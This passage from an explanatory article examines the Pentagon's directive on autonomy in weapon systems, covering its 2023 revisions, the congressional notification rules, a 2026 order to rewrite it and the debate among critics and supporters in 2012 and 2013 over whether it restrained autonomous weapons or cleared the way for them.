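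The 2023 version of the directive broadened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Carter's 2012 version exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended a crewed base or the crewed platform carrying them. The 2023 version also exempts "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the base or platform it defends. Scharre points out that this removes a physical safeguard, since people beside a malfunctioning weapon can shut it down by hand.

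A new fourth exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so a Phalanx on an uncrewed boat would no longer need senior review. It is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. The exemption covers only force against equipment, but Kallenborn noted that an enemy tank usually has people inside.

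Other changes made the rules tighter or clearer. A weapon now qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption only if it has no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously. This makes up for the omission of Carter's lost-link sentence, because a drone designed to pick its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs review. The glossary now states that a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The six weapons in the table above would still get the same answers under the 2023 text.

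The officials now make seven checks at each stage. Before development, they must also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Weapons that use AI must comply with the department's ethical principles for AI at both stages. An approved weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets takes it beyond what the officials approved.

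The department also fixed problems in the review procedure. Applications go to the policy under secretary's office, a flow chart shows which weapons need review, and a permanent working group advises the services. Purchasing rules must require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair for the basic system, but the wider exemptions changed which weapons senior officials review.

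Waivers became easier to request because the text now joins the reviewing officials with "or", which lets any one of them ask. The waiver clause also no longer rules out waiving the legal review. This probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

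Congress has passed three reporting rules since 2023. One is Section 251 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024, which became law on 22 December 2023, according to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023). It requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defense committees about changes to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, the Congressional Research Service writes. Another, in the 2025 act, requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees may therefore know more about the reviews than the public does.

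Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state the waiver's intended length. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Section 1061 added this rule to Title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces, as section 130g.

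The rule is in force. PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* reproduces section 130g from the Code as it stood in May 2026. The rule applies to "any successor directive", so reissuing the policy would not exempt the Pentagon. The notices go to the committees, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

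Section 3(a) of President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. It also requires annual reviews. Carter's original already had a five-year deadline, so only the yearly pace is new, although CSIS describes the reviews as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum does not mention the senior review, and its general aims could support either loosening or tightening it. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official might count the two rounds of approval among those barriers. It also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what the reviewers have to check.

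A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such an accident. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

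As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there is no public record of an updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, section 251 requires it to notify the defense committees.

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, reported on 30 September that the department had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. Neither article mentions a revised directive. The 2023 version makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible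 for submitting weapons for review. If the new command gains the power to develop its own weapons, the department will probably have to add it to that list.

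## How did outsiders first react to the directive?

The Pentagon released the directive quietly on the day before Thanksgiving, and most of the commentary appeared the following week. On 27 November, Wittes (2012) reprinted all of paragraph 4, the core of the policy, in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* on the legal blog Lawfare. Commentators could therefore check the text easily, but they still disagreed about whether it restrained autonomous weapons or cleared the way for them.

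### The claim that a human would always decide

Spencer Ackerman, a reporter for Wired, read the directive as a promise that whenever an American flying robot released a lethal weapon, it would be "the result of a decision made by an accountable human being". Reason's *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control* repeated the line. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* also said that a human must always be "in-the-loop" when lethal force is used.

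Ackerman's description fitted the drones of the time. Stephen Townley, an American diplomat, told the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013 that human operators controlled the weapons on US unmanned aircraft "at all times", according to Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013). But the directive does not guarantee that this will continue, since under 4.d three officials can approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, including people. Ackerman also reported that senior officials would have to certify new weapons, and joked that lawyers could now argue about the meaning of "appropriate".

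In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, doubted Ackerman's reading. She thought the document offered the Pentagon more flexibility than structure. The idea that machines would attack only equipment did not reassure her, because a strike on a generator can kill dialysis patients.

Carpenter considered the required legal review the strongest clause because reviewers who took it seriously would have to ask whether anyone could limit the effects of an unsupervised weapon after its release. Human rights groups were asking the same question. She acknowledged that her argument was weakened because the treaty article she relied on belongs to a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not joined.

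### Was it a ten-year moratorium?

In January 2013, the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in *Terminating the Terminator* that the directive "should have declared a five-year moratorium" on deploying autonomous weapons.

That April, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic took the opposite view. Their *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. In a press release the next day, Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons.

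In a UN report the same month, Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that the United States was "imposing a form of moratorium". He had consulted members of the campaign that Human Rights Watch coordinated against these weapons, so the idea may have come from them, though he may also have reached it independently.

Human Rights Watch built its reading from three parts of the text:

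- It treated paragraph 4.c.(3), which lets autonomous weapons use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a ban on their using lethal force.
- It treated the approval route in 4.d as a waiver of that ban.
- It took the ten years from the expiry date in paragraph 7.

The first two steps rest on a misreading of the text. Paragraph 4.c.(3) is an exemption from senior review, and 4.d is the normal route for weapons that are not exempt. A military service could have applied for approval the day after Carter signed the directive, whereas a true moratorium would have blocked all approvals until it ended. In the directive, "waiver" refers only to the Deputy Secretary's power to set aside most of the review.

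The ten-year period was not a pause either, because the requirement for three signatures would have ended if the directive had expired. Human Rights Watch itself acknowledged in its 2023 review of the reissued directive that the expiry date was not specific to autonomous weapons. A Defense Department spokesman told Mark Gubrud, a critic of the policy, that such dates were routine and that the directive was "not a moratorium on anything".

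Calling the directive a moratorium is easier to defend as a description of what happened, because no weapon had gone through the senior review by March 2019. But some writers later dropped the qualification "in effect". For example, Eurasia Review's *Lethal Autonomous Systems And The Future Of Warfare* states that the policy "placed a ten-year moratorium" on development.

### What Human Rights Watch wanted

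*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, called for a treaty and national laws to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any country had them.

The report argued that these weapons would be unlikely to meet the main requirements of the law of war in the most common kinds of modern battle. It would be unclear who was legally responsible for a robot's actions. Robots would feel no compassion, and an autocrat could turn them on his own people without worrying that they would refuse.

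Human Rights Watch's proposed ban did not cover defensive guns such as the Phalanx, which the report classed as "automatic" because they follow a set sequence in a structured setting. The group therefore had few objections to the directive's exemption for supervised defenses. It also welcomed the Pentagon's acknowledgment that failures could cause unintended engagements, and the broad scope of the rules, which cover weapons from design to use.

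The praise also served the campaign for a ban. Steve Goose, who directed the organization's arms division, said in the press release that US policy should "lay the basis for a permanent, comprehensive ban". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, was due to begin work in London a week later.

Human Rights Watch asked whether a single operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the directive's human judgment standard. This is one of its best criticisms, and the text does not resolve it. The group also objected that the directive does not define the "urgent military operational need" that justifies a waiver, which leaves officials free to interpret the phrase broadly.

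Its objection to the testing rules is weaker. It argued that testers could hardly prove that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances, because they cannot fully recreate an enemy who adapts. That is true, but the directive does not require such proof.

Human Rights Watch warned that weapons sold abroad could reach abusive governments. Paragraph 4.e of the directive requires foreign sales to follow the existing procedures for protecting American technology, and the under secretary for policy approves the department's position on each sale. The concern was reasonable because the directive adds no separate check on whether a buyer would train its operators or supervise the weapon.

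Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the policy did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which had carried out drone strikes of its own. This was a gap in American policy, but no Pentagon directive could have closed it.

Ten years later the organization was more critical, calling the 2023 version "an inadequate response" that kept many of the old faults. It still described the 2012 policy as an important, if imperfect, step. But it was now using a different standard of comparison, because more than 70 countries wanted a treaty.

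### Gubrud's case that the directive cleared the way

Gubrud belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which also wanted a ban. His first analysis, *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012), was mixed. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men", and thought this showed some sensitivity to the danger. He also approved of counting supervised weapons as autonomous. One reason to do so, which Heyns later gave, is that a supervisor may be unable to override decisions a machine makes in nanoseconds.

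But Gubrud also noticed that the directive did not rule out lethal weapons that target people. It included separate guidelines for approving them, which suggested to him that approval "would not be extraordinary". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted his remark about sensitivity but left out this warning.

By September 2013 he was much more critical. He set out his case in ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, an article that also ran in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*:

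1. The directive draws a line at weapons that would select human targets, or use bullets and bombs, by machine decision. It does not say that nobody should cross the line, and three signatures are enough to do so.
2. Semi-autonomous weapons need no extra signatures. They may use any kind of force against any target, including people.
3. Such a weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets and decide when to fire. A person must select the target, but the directive does not specify how, so a spoken "OK" or a gesture might be enough.
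4. A machine with all those abilities would need at most a trivial modification, perhaps a hack, to work without the person.
5. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous even though they home in on targets alone after launch. The directive does not limit the technology in their seekers, so developers could build weapons for "hunt-and-kill missions" without senior review.

Gubrud concluded that the policy's message was "full speed ahead". He believed it overrode long-standing resistance inside the armed forces. At a 2003 meeting, for example, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers doubted they could ever approve autonomous weapons, because they assumed robots could not distinguish civilians from combatants.

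His article also adds to the limited record of how the directive came about. He reported that the Pentagon convened the drafting group in the spring of 2011, and that Carter, as chief weapons buyer, had commissioned the Defense Science Board study that urged greater use of autonomy. Carter's role in that study makes it more plausible that he wanted to enable autonomy as well as control it, but does not show what he wanted from the directive.

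The first two steps of Gubrud's argument are correct. The third is mostly right, although the directive's rules on controls would make it hard to justify an operator approving targets without information about them.

The fourth step describes the machine correctly but leaves out the rule in Enclosure 4 against modifying a weapon in this way without senior approval. That rule would not stop a hacker, or an officer willing to ignore it in desperate combat. The glossary also classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous by what it is "intended" to engage, so a weapon able to choose targets could still avoid review.

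The fifth step is overstated. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew fires it in a way that makes the seeker likely to find no targets except the selected ones. A more sophisticated seeker would not by itself meet that condition if the missile were searching a valley full of tanks nobody had selected.

Gubrud asked how the new policy would classify two missiles that Lockheed Martin had been developing in the mid-2000s, one for the Air Force and one for the Army. Both programs were later canceled. The missiles would have flown to an area and roamed it in search of tanks, rocket launchers, radars or people. On the most natural reading of the policy, they are autonomous and need senior review, because no operator would have selected an individual target or a specific group of targets.

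The directive did not define "specific target group", however, so a program office could have tried to argue that all the tanks in an area were one. Even Human Rights Watch blurred the distinction between a specific group and a type of target when it described semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific targets or types of targets". Gubrud had found a weakness in the definition, but the text did not permit what he thought it did.

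### The lawyers who preferred standards to a treaty

When the directive came out, the law professor Kenneth Anderson wrote in *DOD Directive on “Autonomy in Weapons Systems”*, on Opinio Juris, that he and fellow law professor Matthew Waxman were pleased. They had already argued for a similar approach. In "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers", they proposed that governments develop standards as automation advanced, and that the United States start an international discussion of how much autonomy was appropriate.

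Their main reason was that autonomy arrives gradually. Engineers add one automatic function after another, nobody can predict the pace, and the definition of "autonomy" is unclear. Any stopping point set by a treaty would therefore be arbitrary. Under the directive, officials could review a weapon repeatedly, starting at the design stage, to check whether it still left people an appropriate role.

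Anderson thought *Losing Humanity* had no good answer to this problem. It called for both an absolute ban on "development" and reviews as the technology progressed, which he described as mixing "absolute apples with incremental oranges". He could not tell from it when development would become illegal. He expected other countries that were automating their weapons to follow the Pentagon's approach.

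Heyns accepted part of this argument. In a paragraph that cites Anderson and Waxman, he wrote that robotic development is incremental and that "bright lines are difficult to find". But he warned that "technology creep" could lead almost unnoticed to a dangerous situation, and he wanted countries to pause before that happened.

Wallach's main objection was that American standards do not bind anyone else. Even if the Pentagon controlled its own weapons well, he saw no reason to assume that other countries or armed groups would do the same. If one of them deployed crude autonomous weapons, he argued, the US defense industry would use that to justify building better ones. Human Rights Watch agreed that American restraint might not last once rivals had such weapons.

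Wallach also doubted the Pentagon's promise of thorough testing. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had authorized new drone systems before testers had finished evaluating them, and the directive's waiver allowed similar haste. Wallach wanted President Obama to declare by executive order that attacks by fully autonomous weapons already violated the law of war. He presented this as a first step towards an international agreement.

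Anderson and Waxman made the stronger argument about definitions. A treaty would have to define where autonomy begins, and the trouble with the term "specific target group" shows how hard that is even for a single government. But their approach did little to address an arms race, because the directive gave other countries no reason to hold back.

### The directive at the United Nations

Heyns brought the directive into the international debate. His report defined an autonomous weapon in essentially the same way, and he noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed this definition. He commended the policy as an "important initiative" that might help win support for national moratoria.

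The moratoria he proposed were much stricter than Carter's directive. They would have halted the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots, among other activities, until countries agreed on an international framework. The directive allows all of these activities, subject to its approval rules, and requires testing.

In May 2013 Human Rights Watch cited the directive in a letter urging the US government to endorse Heyns's recommendations. The Human Rights Council debated his report on 30 May, the first time governments had discussed autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum. Pakistan supported a ban, Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, and Britain opposed a ban, saying existing law was sufficient.

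Townley, speaking for the United States, thanked Heyns for recognizing the directive but did not call it a moratorium. He described it as a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework" for developing and using autonomous functions, with a "stringent review process" for certain new weapons. He wanted the discussion moved to a forum specializing in the law of war.

In October the United States said the right forum for discussing autonomous weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. It supported an "informal, exploratory discussion" there, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013), and did not cite the directive in its remarks. On 15 November the treaty's members agreed to hold their first meeting on lethal autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014, as Campaign to Stop Killer Robots'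 *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* reported.

That day, two months after Gubrud published the spokesman's denial of a moratorium, Human Rights Watch still described the directive as requiring a human "in-the-loop" unless senior officials waived the policy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was more careful in an account of its first year, attributing the "in-the-loop" requirement to "some views". Anderson had predicted that other countries would follow the Pentagon, but a year after Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch knew of no other country with a written policy.
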